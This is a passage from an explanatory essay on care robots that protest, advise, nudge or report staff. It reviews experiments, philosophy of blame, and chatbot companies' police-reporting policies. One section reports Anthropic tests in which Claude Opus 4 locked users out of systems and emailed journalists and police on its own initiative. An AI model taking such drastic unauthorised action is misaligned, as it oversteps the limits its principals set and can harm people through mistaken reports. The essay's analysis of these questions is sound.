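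This is a correlation, so the explanation is less certain than the finding that the advice failed. People who see a moral mind in a robot may differ from others in ways that also affect their honesty. If reactance is the cause, designers have a problem, because many of the capacities in Malle and Scheutz's list, such as a moral vocabulary and the ability to explain a judgement, would make a robot seem more morally capable and so might make some people less willing to listen to it.

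The result also seems to conflict with Petisca's, in which people cheated less when Pepper told them not to cheat. But Pepper commented on a player's game after a suspicious score, while the advising robot addressed people who had not yet done anything. A general warning implies that the listener is likely to cheat, and an honest listener may resent it. The two experiments also differed in the game, the robot and whether the robot was in the room, so it is not yet clear which difference matters.

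In the tablets case, the comparison mildly supports a robot that stays silent at the start of the medicine round and speaks when someone pockets the tablets. A speech about honesty every evening would probably have little effect.

### Giving people time to think

Advice might work better if people had to think about it, an idea that Wen, Kim and colleagues (2021) came upon partly by accident in *Comparing Strategies for Robot Communication of Role-Grounded Moral Norms*. They paid people online to count every "a", "an" and "the" in two passages, a dull job that tempts people to be careless. Between the passages, a Nao robot on video told some people that they were obliged to provide good data if they accepted payment, and told others that a good paid research participant helps researchers by providing good data. The rest heard no moral message.

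The researchers ran four versions of the experiment, with 316 people in all. The versions differed in when participants filled in a questionnaire about their attitudes to careful work. In three versions the evidence was against any effect on accuracy, though it was weak in two of them. In the fourth, people who had heard the message about being a good participant improved more than the others, with a Bayes factor of 17.6 for the comparison with no message.

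In that version, participants had filled in the questionnaire between the robot's message and the second passage. Wen and colleagues suggest that answering it made them reflect on their role. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers thought of it after seeing the results. Participants in one of the other versions also filled in the questionnaire at that point, and their accuracy showed no such effect. But there were only 55 of them, and they had already answered it once.

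The team therefore tested reflection directly in *On Further Reflection... Moral Reflections Enhance Robotic Moral Persuasive Capability*. They recruited 119 people, who each heard one of the two moral messages. Half then had to write what they thought of the robot's words, and then how convincing they found them and why. They had to spend at least three minutes and type at least 300 characters on each part.

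On average, people who did the writing made 3.6 fewer errors on the second passage than on the first, while those who went straight on to the second passage made 0.2 fewer. The Bayes factor for an effect of reflection was 34.8. It made no difference whether the message was about obligations or about being a good participant, and the data were about five times as probable without such a difference as with one.

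The study had no group that did the writing without hearing a moral message. Six minutes of compulsory writing gives people a rest from counting and suggests to them that the researchers are watching for laziness. Either effect could improve accuracy regardless of what the robot said, so the paper's title overstates what the study shows about the robot's influence.

This kind of reflection would suit the time after an incident but not the bedside, where a man with tablets in his pocket won't write 600 characters about a robot's remark. A care home could ask staff to write a short account whenever the robot refuses an entry, which would also give an honest care worker a chance to explain.

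### Angry androids and persuasive text

Other results cited as evidence of robots' moral influence rest on ratings or hypothetical choices. In experiments published in 2025, ERICA, an android with a realistic woman's face, responded to somebody who broke a rule after a polite reminder. It answered politely, gave reasons, showed displeasure or expressed anger. The 98 people who watched videos of these responses online favoured anger most when the offender ignored COVID-19 rules, and displeasure when he smoked where it was forbidden. They had no clear preference when he only broke his own diet.

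Participants rated how appropriate and effective each reaction was, and how willing they would be to comply, but the research did not test whether a rebuke made anyone put out a cigarette. An "effective" rebuke here is one that viewers expect to work on somebody else, and Kim's results are a reason to distrust such expectations. If people resent a robot that seems to judge them, viewers could rate an angry android as effective even though it would work badly on the smoker.

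Tossell (2025) summarises several experiments, but only one of the results is about what people did. Robots in positions of authority could obtain about as much obedience as human authorities, which is worrying because a robot that people obey can also lead them into wrongdoing. The other results are about judgement and trust. Participants who worked with an industrial robot were more likely to endorse serving the greater good over following an inviolable moral rule, and people sometimes trusted moral recommendations from an AI as much as advice from a human.

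Text from AI systems can change behaviour, at least in writing. The chatbots that Cheng and colleagues tested affected how often people apologised in letters to someone they had quarrelled with. The finding applies better to a resident who asks the robot whether she was unfair to her daughter than to the care worker at the bedside, because the people in the study were already discussing the conflict with the chatbot.

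A robot's physical presence may influence people in a way that text does not. Petisca and colleagues describe an experiment in which a robot asked people to throw expensive-looking textbooks into a bin. People complied far more often when the robot was physically present than when it appeared on video. The advice studies that Kim's team ran in 2021 used video, so they may underestimate the influence of a robot standing beside the person. But in the tower experiment, where the robot was present in both conditions, written protests worked about as well as spoken ones, so a robot that is present may not need to speak.

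### How long the effects last

The effects in these experiments were immediate, and nobody has shown that any of them lasts. Participants decided about the red tower within minutes of the first protest. The whole session with Pepper took about half an hour, and in the reflection experiment people counted carefully straight after writing. None of these researchers brought people back a week later to see whether they were still more honest or careful.

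| What the robot did | Effect on behaviour | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Protested against an order | About half of participants withdrew it, compared with none without protest | Giving in cost them nothing |
| Watched in silence | Slightly less cheating in a laboratory, none that anyone could show in public | Weak statistics, and one unusual session |
| Commented on suspicious scores | Less cheating than when people were alone | Not clearly better than neutral remarks |
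| Gave moral advice beforehand | None found among 1,693 people | Whether a robot in the room would do better |
| Gave a moral message, followed by a writing exercise | More careful work | The writing alone may explain it |

Some of the effects may well fade. In Sagheb and colleagues' driving simulator, people learned to get round a car that always tried to influence them in the same way. Petisca and colleagues wonder whether players would go back to cheating once they realised they faced no consequences. A robot that sobs over its tower would probably also move people less if they had seen it do so many times.

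Hoffman and colleagues expect the effect of a robot's presence to depend on what people learn about it. If people find out that a robot was put there only to discourage cheating, they will probably end up ignoring it, but if robots record and report what people do, the effect might grow. A robot that asks the care worker about the tablets might therefore keep some influence if the nurse in charge follows up on what it saw, but the care worker will probably learn to ignore it if nobody ever does.

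## Standing to criticise, manipulation and moral dependence

Even if a robot's comments reliably reduced theft, the robot might be the wrong one to make them. Standing to blame is the right to criticise someone, and a critic may lack it even when the criticism is correct. If a colleague who steals tablets every week scolds the care worker for taking two, the care worker can answer "Who are you to talk?" without denying that he took them. Whether he could say the same to a robot depends on what gives a critic standing.

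### What a critic needs

Todd (2019), in *A Unified Account of the Moral Standing to Blame*, lists four conditions that philosophers have placed on critics:

- Their blame is not hypocritical.
- They are not involved in the wrongdoing themselves.
- They have good reason to believe that the person deserves blame.
- The wrongdoing is their business.

Todd thinks the last two conditions concern something other than moral standing. In his example, Ian keeps interrupting his partner, and two friends notice. Ian may tell either friend to mind his own business. But one of them, Keegan, treats his own partner the same way, so Ian can also ask who Keegan is to blame him. The other friend should perhaps stay silent, but he is entitled to feel indignant. Keegan isn't entitled even to feel that way, and better evidence against Ian would not change that.

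Todd also argues that involvement matters only for what it reveals about the critic. He imagines two commanders in a Nazi death camp who each order a soldier to sound the alarm if prisoners escape. One supports the regime, so he can't blame the soldier for obeying. The other is secretly sabotaging the camp and chose this soldier because he expected him to let the prisoners go. He can blame the soldier for sounding the alarm, despite having ordered it, because he is committed to the values that condemn the act. For Todd, standing consists in this commitment, which requires at least endorsing the values and being motivated to some degree to act on them.

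The care-home robot has never stolen a tablet, and the medicine round is its business because it keeps the record. But it follows the rule about doses because somebody installed that rule, and a robot that cares about nothing doesn't endorse the rules it follows. The care worker could add that the robot would enter false doses if the manager changed its settings. Todd is inclined to accept that people lack standing to blame someone if they would have done the same thing in that person's place.

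A person might also steal after a brain injury, which weakens the point about settings. It is fairer to compare how the robot and a person behave under ordinary pressure. If the robot refuses to make false entries whoever gives the order, it acts on the norm more consistently than many people do. But it still doesn't endorse the norm, so on Todd's account it has no standing to blame the care worker.

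### Somebody to answer for the criticism

A critic should also be accountable. The philosopher Stephen Darwall holds that moral demands depend on people recognising one another's authority to make them, and *AI and the second person standpoint* applies this view to AI. If a colleague falsely accuses the care worker, the care worker can demand an apology, and the colleague may feel ashamed. A robot can produce the words of an apology, but it suffers nothing for having been wrong.

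Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, argues that moral authority depends partly on the life of the person speaking. The same remark can be profound from an admirable person and banal on a tea towel. Machines have no lives of this kind, and they lack the expressive faces and bodies that help people tell wisdom from glibness. In Sparrow's view, a machine can therefore offer moral advice only in the way a book can.

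In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and Flenady (2025) extend this argument to statements of fact. They follow the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that asserting something means taking responsibility for defending it. Brandom describes a parrot that reliably squawks "That is red!" when it sees something red. A listener can infer that something red is nearby, as they could from a measuring instrument, but the parrot has not told anybody anything. Sparrow and Flenady think that AI systems are like the parrot, and that their outputs can justify a belief or an action only if a person vouches for them.

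On this view, the robot's report that two tablets left the room is like the sound of a smoke alarm. This does little to weaken the case for reporting, because an alarm needs no standing to criticise. The nurse in charge can watch the recording and then speak to the care worker in her own name. A rebuke from the robot at the bedside is harder to defend because no person has checked it. If the rebuke is mistaken, the manager can only cite the robot's output, which Sparrow and Flenady do not accept as a justification.

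Other philosophers think that machines can be responsible. In *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, Gogoshin (2021) argues that people can't see each other's motives, so in practice they hold one another responsible mostly on the basis of behaviour. She concludes that a responsible agent is one that can reliably follow the norms of its community, and that a robot able to do this for its role would qualify as a member of the moral community. Hannah Altehenger and two co-authors argue that the behaviour of some AI systems can show "quality of will", and that the systems can therefore be blameworthy for it.

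Even if they are right, it doesn't follow that a robot may blame people. Gogoshin says blame involves two roles and examines only the role of the one being blamed. A trainee is responsible for her own conduct but may still lack the standing to reprimand the ward manager. Gogoshin's standard is also hard to meet. A detector that flags ten innocent colleagues for every thief would not reliably follow the norm against accusing people without good evidence.

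Her most useful suggestion is for institutions to take responsibility on behalf of those who cannot, including robots, which can't feel guilt or make amends. She points out that some people can't give those they have wronged a satisfying response either, for example because of addiction or mental disorder. A care home could take responsibility for its robot by naming a manager who reviews what it says about staff and apologises when it is wrong.

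The home has to make this visible, because people may otherwise direct their anger at the machine. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) cites a study in which participants read about moral violations based on publicised AI failures and attributed more wrongness to the AI, but not to the organisation, programmers or users behind it. Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame*, found that when people blamed one agent more, they blamed the other less, whether the agents were human or machine. A robot that seems to criticise staff on its own behalf could therefore draw blame away from the home. Wasserziehr, in *Don't blame AI for its mistakes*, warns that humanising AI makes it easier for its creators to avoid responsibility.

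### Authority without standing

Defenders of intervention can reply that the robot speaks for an institution, so its own standing doesn't matter. Lacey and Pickard (2020), in *Why Standing to Blame May be Lost but Authority to Hold Accountable Retained*, give an example that supports this reply. A parent goes out and leaves an older son in charge, with instructions to send his sister to her room if she misbehaves. He provokes her until she starts overturning furniture. He has lost the standing to blame her, but he still has the authority to send her to her room and would be wrong not to use it. If he also taunts her, she can fairly answer that he made her do it.

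Lacey and Pickard conclude that the authority to regulate someone's behaviour is separate from the standing to condemn it. A care home can give its robot authority to refuse false entries and call the nurse, and the robot doesn't need a moral life of its own to use that authority. Telling the care worker that he is a disgrace would be like the brother's taunts, because it would add condemnation that the job doesn't require.

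*Why does possessing standing to blame matter* (2025) mentions a rival approach that treats standing as a power to hold somebody responsible. This approach would better support the robot's standing, since an institution can delegate a power but not commitment to a value. But a home can pass on only the authority it has, and it must choose a delegate fit to use it. Lacey and Pickard note that the son might be too young for the job, or the parent too abusive to give it to him. A robot that often misreads what it sees is similarly unfit.

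Suppose the manager has told staff to record doses that nobody gave, so that inspectors see a complete sheet. The care worker could then reject a lecture on honesty from the home or its robot as hypocritical. The robot should still refuse his false entry, because the next nurse will rely on the record.

A robot's standing to speak for a community of colleagues is more doubtful than its standing to speak for an employer. In the formal refusal that Mott and colleagues tested, "on this team, we don't ask such things", the robot invokes the team's authority. They warn that a robot may deceive people by appealing to membership of a human group. They also cite evidence that people expect to have more power over a robot than over a human in the same role, so the care worker may resent hearing "we" from something he regards as equipment. The robot would claim less by saying "The home's rule is that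 I record only what I see", and he could check whether that is true.

Another reply is that the robot can state a norm without blaming anybody. A calm tone may not be enough, because an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes theories on which blame doesn't require anger. J. J. C. Smart identified blame with a kind of grading that implies moral responsibility but can be done dispassionately. On his view, a robot that calmly tells a man with tablets in his pocket that taking someone else's medicine is wrong comes close to blaming him, because everyone knows the remark is about him. "I can't record a dose that I didn't see her take" is further from blame because it is about the robot's own conduct.

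The objection from standing therefore rules out robots that condemn a person's character, but not robots that ask questions, refuse or call the nurse. Whether it rules out rebukes for a particular act depends on the circumstances. Lacey and Pickard say that critics without standing may still be right to pursue a matter if something important is at stake and nobody else is better placed. If the care worker is about to slap a resident and nobody else is there, the robot should tell him to stop. If the nurse is down the corridor, the robot can leave the criticism to her.

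### Nudges and false feelings

A robot could influence people without criticising them by changing how their choices are presented. Jason Borenstein and Ronald Arkin asked in *Robotic Nudges* (2016) whether companion robots should nudge their users to be more ethical, and used John Rawls's principles of justice to illustrate what that could mean. For instance, a robot in a playroom might look pleased when a child shares a toy, and say nothing about fairness.

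Critics can accuse such a robot of manipulation (influencing people in ways that bypass their reasons) or paternalism (steering people for their own good against their wishes). A hidden nudge that gets the care worker to leave the tablets behind may be manipulative, but it isn't paternalistic because it protects the resident rather than the care worker. A robot that tells the resident every ten minutes that her tablets are good for her, after she has asked it to stop, is openly paternalistic.

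Whether an influence is manipulative depends largely on whether people can see it, argue with it and ignore it:

| Influence on the care worker | Can he see it? | Can he contest it? | Can he ignore it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden nudge: the record opens with "not given" already selected | He sees the entry but may not know that somebody chose it to steer him | Hardly, because nobody has said anything to him | Yes, if he notices that he can change it |
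| Open reminder: "Her evening dose is due" | Yes | Yes, if the robot has the time wrong | Yes |
| Stated reason: "I can't record a dose that I didn't see her take" | Yes | Yes, by explaining what happened | He can ignore the words but can't make the robot enter the dose |
| Emotional display: the robot sobs | He sees the sobbing but may not know that the robot feels nothing | No, because it makes no claim that he could answer | With difficulty |

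Defenders of nudges reply that the form has to open in some state, and that preselecting "given" would steer people too. They are right that a designer can't avoid choosing a default, but some defaults steer less than others. Both preselected entries are also dangerous here. If the care worker accepts a false "given", the resident stays in pain, and if he accepts a false "not given", the next nurse may give her a second dose. An empty required field is safer than either, and it makes him state what happened.

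Another defence is that ordinary blame bypasses reasons as well. Gogoshin describes a man who promises to help a friend move house but stays in a bar to watch the end of a match. The friend's resentment motivates him to keep his promises to avoid more resentment, but resentment isn't what makes breaking a promise wrong. Gogoshin argues that blame works mainly by conditioning behaviour in this way, and that the fear of embarrassment can even draw attention away from the moral reason.

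If Gogoshin is right, an open rebuke can share the main fault of a hidden nudge. That is a reason to improve the rebuke, but it doesn't excuse the nudge. Gogoshin notes that people generally don't treat mature adults as targets for behavioural management, and that children should get fuller explanations as they grow up. The robot could say, "If I record it as given, nobody will know that she still needs it." That reason is about the resident, and the care worker can weigh it even if he doesn't care what the robot thinks of him.

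Emotional displays are harder to defend because they mislead. UNSW describes Kasper, a child-sized robot for children with autism and learning difficulties, which says "that hurts" when a child hits it and "that feels good" when touched gently. Kasper has no feelings. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) states that the OECD and UNESCO principles on AI and the EU's AI Act prohibit deceptive engineering that encourages people to mistake AI for something human-like.

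Kasper's lines are probably defensible, as a puppet's are, because the adults know what the robot is, chose it for this exercise and can explain it to the child later. A care home that made its robot sob at staff would have no such excuse. The Nao robot that pleaded for its tower changed what people ordered it to do, but that does not make the method honest.

Robots that choose responses by their predicted effects need an explicit rule against false statements. Suppose such a robot finds that people return tablets more often when it falsely says the nurse is on her way than when it asks a question. If its score counts only returned tablets, it will choose the lie. The designer therefore has to remove false statements from the robot's options before it compares them.

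For less clear cases, a designer can ask whether the nudge would still work, and whether staff would accept it, if the home told them about it. A reminder easily passes this test, and a preselected entry might pass if it were safe, but a lie about the nurse would not. The objection about manipulation therefore rules out deception and influence that depends on staff not knowing about it, and requires other interventions to be open.

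Paternalism depends more on whose wish the robot is carrying out. If a resident asks it to remind her about her drinking, the reminders serve a goal she chose, and she can tell it to stop. If her daughter asked for them, the robot is enforcing the daughter's wishes. A resident with dementia may ask for help in the morning and refuse it by evening, and the robot can't tell which request to respect. The people responsible for her care have to decide that, as they would if a human carer were giving the reminders.

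### Losing the habit of noticing

Open, honest interventions could still leave people worse at moral judgement. Shannon Vallor named this worry "moral deskilling" in a 2015 paper. People learn through practice to notice and respond to wrongdoing, so machines that do this for them may weaken the skill. Before the home had a robot, anyone who saw someone pocket tablets had to decide whether to speak up, whereas now they can assume that the robot saw it too.

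Some invented figures show how this could matter. In the earlier calculation, a robot that waited for three pieces of evidence caught 5.6 thefts out of ten. Suppose that staff used to catch seven out of ten without it, and that the thefts it misses are no harder for them to spot than the others:

| | Caught by the robot | Caught only by staff | Total out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| No robot | 0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
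| Robot, and staff stay alert | 5.6 | 70% of 4.4 = 3.1 | 8.7 |
| Robot, and staff notice only 10% of what it misses | 5.6 | 10% of 4.4 = 0.4 | 6.0 |

If the staff relax that much, the home will catch fewer thefts than it did before it bought the robot. But a home whose staff had caught only half of the thefts would still catch more than before. So how much deskilling matters in practice depends on how alert people were to begin with and how much they relax.

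People may also hand over decisions they should make themselves. Sparrow imagines Adam, whose father is in a coma after a car accident. If the doctors stop treatment, the father's organs could save three people. If they continue, he will probably live another ten years in poorer health. Adam consults an app trained on ethics journals and interviews with ethicists, does what it suggests and sleeps well that night.

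Sparrow considers this a caricature of moral reasoning. He contrasts Adam with Brian, who uses an app to calculate mortgage payments, and with Charles, who follows an engineer's advice about a noise in his car. Nobody would call Brian or Charles shallow for trusting an expert. Adam's decision is his own in a way that theirs are not, and if he regrets it, he will feel remorse for what he did, whatever the app suggested.

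The comparison helps identify which kinds of dependence matter. A carer is like Brian if she relies on the robot to know when a dose is due, and at worst she loses the skill of remembering times. She is like Adam if she lets the robot decide whether to press a frightened resident to take her tablets.

Sparrow's argument shows more convincingly that Adam remains responsible than that a machine's advice is worthless. He accepts that facts and some new ways of thinking about a problem are useful whoever supplies them. The robot can tell the carer how many doses the resident has refused this week, or that she refuses only when she is alone, and leave the decision to the carer.

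People won't necessarily choose help that keeps them using their own judgement. Participants in experiments by Cheng and colleagues were more willing to return to the chatbot that flattered them. A care home that let staff ratings shape its robot could end up with one that all the staff consult and that never disagrees with them.

### Rebukes that help people improve

Some researchers expect criticism from robots to strengthen people's moral abilities. Zhu, Williams and colleagues (2020), in *Blame-Laden Moral Rebukes and the Morally Competent Robot*, base their argument on Confucian ethics. In this tradition, a good friend cares about your character and so tells you when you are going wrong instead of pleasing you. They think a robot teammate should do the same, even if it has to be impolite.

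Zhu and colleagues expect rebukes to work through what the philosopher Mencius called the heart of shame, an innate tendency that can grow into the virtue of righteousness. A person who hears a rebuke may blush or sweat, and Confucian thinkers treat such reactions as part of moral thought. Zhu and colleagues hope people will gradually learn to examine their own conduct, so that self-blame replaces the robot's blame. People would then need the robot less over time, which answers the worry about dependence.

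The tradition also limits when to rebuke someone. The later Confucian Wang Fuzhi held that blame should come promptly, while a selfish desire is still slight. Zhu and colleagues infer that it is better for a robot to object when it recognises a bad intention in a request than after the harm is done. In the care home, the robot would object when the man asks for the false entry. The tradition also holds that people should blame a friend only if they expect it to help the friend reflect and improve.

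That second condition may count against many of the rebukes the argument is meant to support. Kim and colleagues found no sign that a robot's moral advice deterred cheating, and people who saw more moral capacity in the robot cheated more. If the care worker is likely to get angry and learn nothing, a Confucian friend would keep quiet or find another way to reach him.

Zhu and colleagues also acknowledge that it may not be appropriate for a son to rebuke his father, because of the difference in power. They reply that robots will rarely play the part of a son. But if people expect to have more power over a robot than over a human colleague, as Mott and colleagues report, a robot that takes orders from staff may resemble the son more than the friend. Criticism is also easier to take from a friend because a friend has faults too and accepts correction in return.

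Zhu and colleagues present the benefits as hypotheses to test, including that language about roles will make people reflect more than language about rules. In the later experiment on reflection by Wen and colleagues, the kind of message made no difference, but the writing exercise seemed to help. Time to think may therefore matter more than the kind of reason given or the discomfort of being rebuked.

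Cappuccio's virtuous robotics relies less on shame. He and his co-authors want robots to encourage virtues such as generosity, courage and compassion by making people aware of what they are doing. Cappuccio compares the robot to a mirror that "puts you in front of yourself". For example, at the end of a shift, a care-home robot might show a care worker the doses he recorded and ask whether anything is missing.

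His co-author Eduardo Sandoval thinks that human company is the best way to cultivate virtue and that social robots are probably second, ahead of phone apps. He bases this partly on his own experience with exercise and meditation apps, which is weak evidence for a ranking. The mirror also works best for people who already want to improve. It may help a tired carer who has become careless about the record, but a thief will falsely confirm that the list is complete.

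Moral dependence is a reason not to let a robot make the final decision on a question like Adam's. It also affects how a robot should use questions, reminders and refusals, though it doesn't rule them out. The robot could wait a few seconds before a routine reminder to give staff a chance to remember, and give fewer reminders to those who usually do. It should not wait when a resident could come to harm, because preventing an overdose matters more than a carer's moral education.

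## Reporting wrongdoing, surveillance and who controls the robot

Calling the nurse in charge is riskier for the care worker than asking him directly, although it has so far looked like the safe choice for a robot that has neither the evidence to judge him nor the standing to rebuke him. If he has a good explanation for the tablets, asking him can end the matter at the bedside. If the robot tells the nurse that he pocketed them, she may tell the manager, who can suspend him. The robot can correct its report when the tablets turn up in the medicine room ten minutes later, but the manager may still remember the episode when she decides whose contract to renew.

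A robot that reports people also changes how they behave near it. The care home wants staff to stop stealing, but staff may also stop complaining about the rota. To catch the few people who do wrong, the robot has to watch everybody, including residents who are undressing or crying.

### What people asked about a robot that refuses

The robot in the online replication by Mott and colleagues refused improper requests but did not report anyone. About 20 of the 200 participants still worried about what it might record or pass on, although the researchers had not mentioned privacy. One asked whether the robot would tell anyone else about the request, or tell the absent teammate later.

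Others asked about power:

- 17 were concerned that the robot could enforce its designers' norms on people.
- 16 were uneasy about whether the organisation gave the robot authority over human workers.
- About 15 brought up the values and biases of the robot's creators.
- About 6 considered how far the robot could influence what people do.

These are small shares of 200 people, but nobody had prompted them, so more would probably have agreed if asked directly. One participant expected recording to deter people from saying the wrong thing or asking "stupid questions". In a care home that would be dangerous, because a trainee who is unsure about a dose needs to ask.

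Mott and colleagues conclude that designers should put these ethical risks ahead of the robot's choice of words, and that the risks may sometimes outweigh the benefits of responding at all. They are particularly worried about companion robots for adolescents, who may talk about their mental health or sexuality without understanding the risks.

Reporting also makes a refusal harsher. Even the polite sentence about the unseen dose comes close to a threat if the robot reports every refusal to the manager.

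### What chatbot companies tell the police

The makers of chatbots have already had to decide when to report their users. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) described a small team that reviewed conversations in which users seemed to be planning to harm others. If the team found an imminent threat of serious physical harm, OpenAI might tell the police. It did not report cases of self-harm to them, out of respect for users' privacy.

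In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged the ChatGPT account of a person who later carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. In a letter to Canada's minister for AI, O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, explained that reviewers found no credible and imminent planning, so OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police. The company has since loosened its criteria for contacting the police, and a user no longer has to mention a target, a method and a time. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the same account today.

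The ban did not keep the perpetrator off ChatGPT. OpenAI discovered a second account after the authorities released the perpetrator's name. A ban, like a robot's refusal, does not stop the person from going ahead.

British Columbia has sued OpenAI in California. The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said the company had refused to share the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*).

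A report to the police in June 2025 might not have prevented the shooting, since they would have had to act on conversations in which reviewers saw no concrete plan. The case stands out because a shooting followed, but nobody outside the company can count the equally alarming accounts whose owners never hurt anyone. A looser threshold for reporting will send police to some of those people.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the newer procedure. Software flags a conversation, trained staff read it in context, and the more worrying cases go to a deeper investigation. The company notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to others. Users can appeal against a ban, but an appeal does little to remedy a police visit.

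For people at risk of harming themselves, the company has tried a gentler method. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that works in five steps:

1. An adult user nominates another adult, who has to accept.
2. If the software detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this contact.
3. It encourages the user to get in touch with the contact first, and suggests ways to begin.
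4. Trained staff review the situation, usually aiming to finish within an hour.
5. If they share the concern, the contact receives a short message with the general reason but no transcript.

This would suit a resident who wants her daughter to know if she stops eating. It isn't enough for the care worker, who is unlikely to nominate anyone to hear about his thefts, but two of its features could still be used in his case. The robot can tell him that it is going to call the nurse, and it can tell the nurse only part of what it knows. Saying "Room four hasn't had her evening painkillers" would get the resident her dose without accusing anyone. The robot would add what its camera recorded if the nurse asked, or if the tablets were still missing at the end of the shift.

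### Reports that nobody asked for

Under all of these OpenAI procedures, a person decides whether to tell anyone outside the company about a user. A model with access to email could skip that step. In tests it described in May 2025, Anthropic gave its model Claude Opus 4 control of a computer, an instruction to take initiative and evidence of serious wrongdoing by its users. The model often took drastic action, such as locking users out of systems or emailing journalists and law enforcement.

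In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic accepts that an AI could in principle be right to report severe misconduct to outsiders once it has exhausted other options. But for now, Anthropic wants Claude to rule this out unless somebody has authorised it. Its reasons are that Claude's judgement isn't good enough yet, that mistakes could do serious harm and that society has no arrangements for dealing with such reports.

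All three reasons apply to a care robot, so it should report only to people the home has named in advance. At least one of them needs to be from outside the management. If the manager has told staff to record doses that nobody gave, a robot that can report only to her will be informing the person responsible. The home could name an inspector or a residents' advocate for such cases when it installs the robot, which would then be authorised to report to them.

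### When a report is worth its cost

The usual legal model for a duty to report comes from psychotherapy. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, a patient told his therapist that he meant to kill a young woman, and later killed her. The California Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect people whom their patients seriously endanger. According to Lawfare, it is largely unresolved what should happen when a chatbot receives the warning instead of a clinician.

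Supporters of a duty to report can point to cases in which a human professional would have had to act. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) mentions a 29-year-old woman who asked ChatGPT to help write her suicide note. The chatbot didn't encourage her to kill herself, but it told no one, whereas a therapist would have had to report the danger.

Fortune (2026) gives reasons for caution about a duty to report. Even trained clinicians find violence hard to predict, so such a duty would produce many false alarms, with real consequences for the people reported. A chatbot may also have hundreds of millions of users, while a therapist sees dozens of patients. If the law punished companies for failing to act on what they detect, some might monitor less.

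A former OpenAI investigator named Marple is more optimistic about accuracy. In The Star's *When chatbots are used to plan violence* (2026), he explains that a chatbot conversation is easier to judge than a web search for "how to bomb" because the user has written much more. But he says false alarms still come from novelists, people indulging in fantasy and researchers who invent threats to test the system. A robot with only a few seconds of silent video is more like the search engine, because it has little context to judge from.

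Marple wants chatbot companies to file suspicious-activity reports, as banks do for payments that may be linked to crime. A regulator could then look for patterns before anyone visited the person reported. But if a care home copied the idea, most of its reports would be about innocent staff, because only about 9% of the robot's theft alarms in the earlier example were correct. A care worker who often carries refused tablets could be reported many times without doing anything wrong.

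More context would reduce such errors, but the system would have to store it. OpenAI describes "safety summaries" that carry information from earlier conversations into later ones, because signs of danger can be subtle and spread over many messages. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. A care robot with similar notes might learn that one man always returns refused tablets after supper, but it would also be keeping a file on his habits, and any mistake in it could count against him for months.

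People can also misuse a reporting system. Futurism raises the possibility of "swatting", in which somebody poses as another person and makes violent threats so that armed police raid that person's home. Many of its readers objected to sending armed officers, who may have little training in calming people down, to a mental health crisis. In the care home, a colleague with a grudge could falsely tell the robot that he saw the man steal. The robot should therefore pass on only what its own sensors recorded, or say who told it the rest.

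Reporting can also discourage people from confiding in the robot. A resident who tells it at night that she is tired of living may want company, and if a nurse appears every time, she will probably stop saying it. Staff would then miss a warning they might have needed later. A robot can reduce this loss by explaining, before anyone confides in it, what it will report.

The case for reporting is strongest when the harm is serious and imminent, the victim can't call for help and nobody else knows. A robot that sees somebody hit a resident with dementia should alert the nurse at once, and call an outside emergency number if she doesn't answer. In the painkiller case, only the missed dose is urgent enough to report at once. The robot should neither report nor store complaints about the rota, which fall outside its job.

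### A camera that works the night shift

People could still object to being watched even if the robot made fewer reports. In *Under the Robot's Gaze*, Lintvedt (2024) argues that social robots can exert disciplinary power over people through their sensors and constant presence, even when nobody looks at the recordings. A ceiling camera does some of this too, but a robot can also follow a resident to her bathroom and chat to her about her family.

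Wen and Williams call one version of the problem "norm policing". They want robots to call out violations without becoming surveillance machines or tools that police and other state bodies could misuse. They treat this balance as a long-term goal for the field and do not explain how to reach it.

Once recordings exist, outsiders can ask for them. Under its *Government User Data Request Policy* (2026), OpenAI hands over user data only in response to valid legal process, or if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. Governments are requesting data more often. The figures below come from OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* and its later web page, *Trust & transparency*.

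| Type of request | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Account information, without content | 224 | 620 |
| Content, such as conversations | 75 | 146 |
| Emergency | 10 | 28 |

In the earlier period, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 146, 62 and 1 of these requests respectively. These totals are tiny for a service with hundreds of millions of users, and growth in its use may explain part of the increase. They are less reassuring for a care home, where one order for one evening's video could cover every resident on the corridor, most of whom have nothing to do with the case.

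The simplest protection is for the robot to keep as little video as possible. It could process images on board, save video only from the medicine round and delete it after a few days unless it shows an unexplained event. It could also report numbers instead of names. From July 2027, California will require operators of companion chatbots to report every year to its Office of Suicide Prevention without including personal information about users, according to a California Assembly analysis. A monthly count of doses that left the room would show a care home whether it has a problem with its procedures. The count wouldn't identify a thief, but it might lead the home to put a return box for refused tablets by each door. Anyone who pocketed a tablet would then find it much harder to explain why.

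### Who can change the rules

Whoever controls the robot's settings decides whose conduct it reports. Hou, Cheon and Jung (2024) distinguish, among other views, power as domination from power as empowerment, and the care robot could provide either. If the manager presses a junior carer to sign for a dose that nobody gave, the carer has some protection because she can answer that the robot won't accept it. If only the manager receives the robot's reports, the robot adds to her power over her staff.

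Surveillance will also burden some people more than others. Care workers spend the night at the bedside and managers don't, so even a robot that detects wrongdoing with perfect accuracy will collect far more evidence about the people with the least power in the building.

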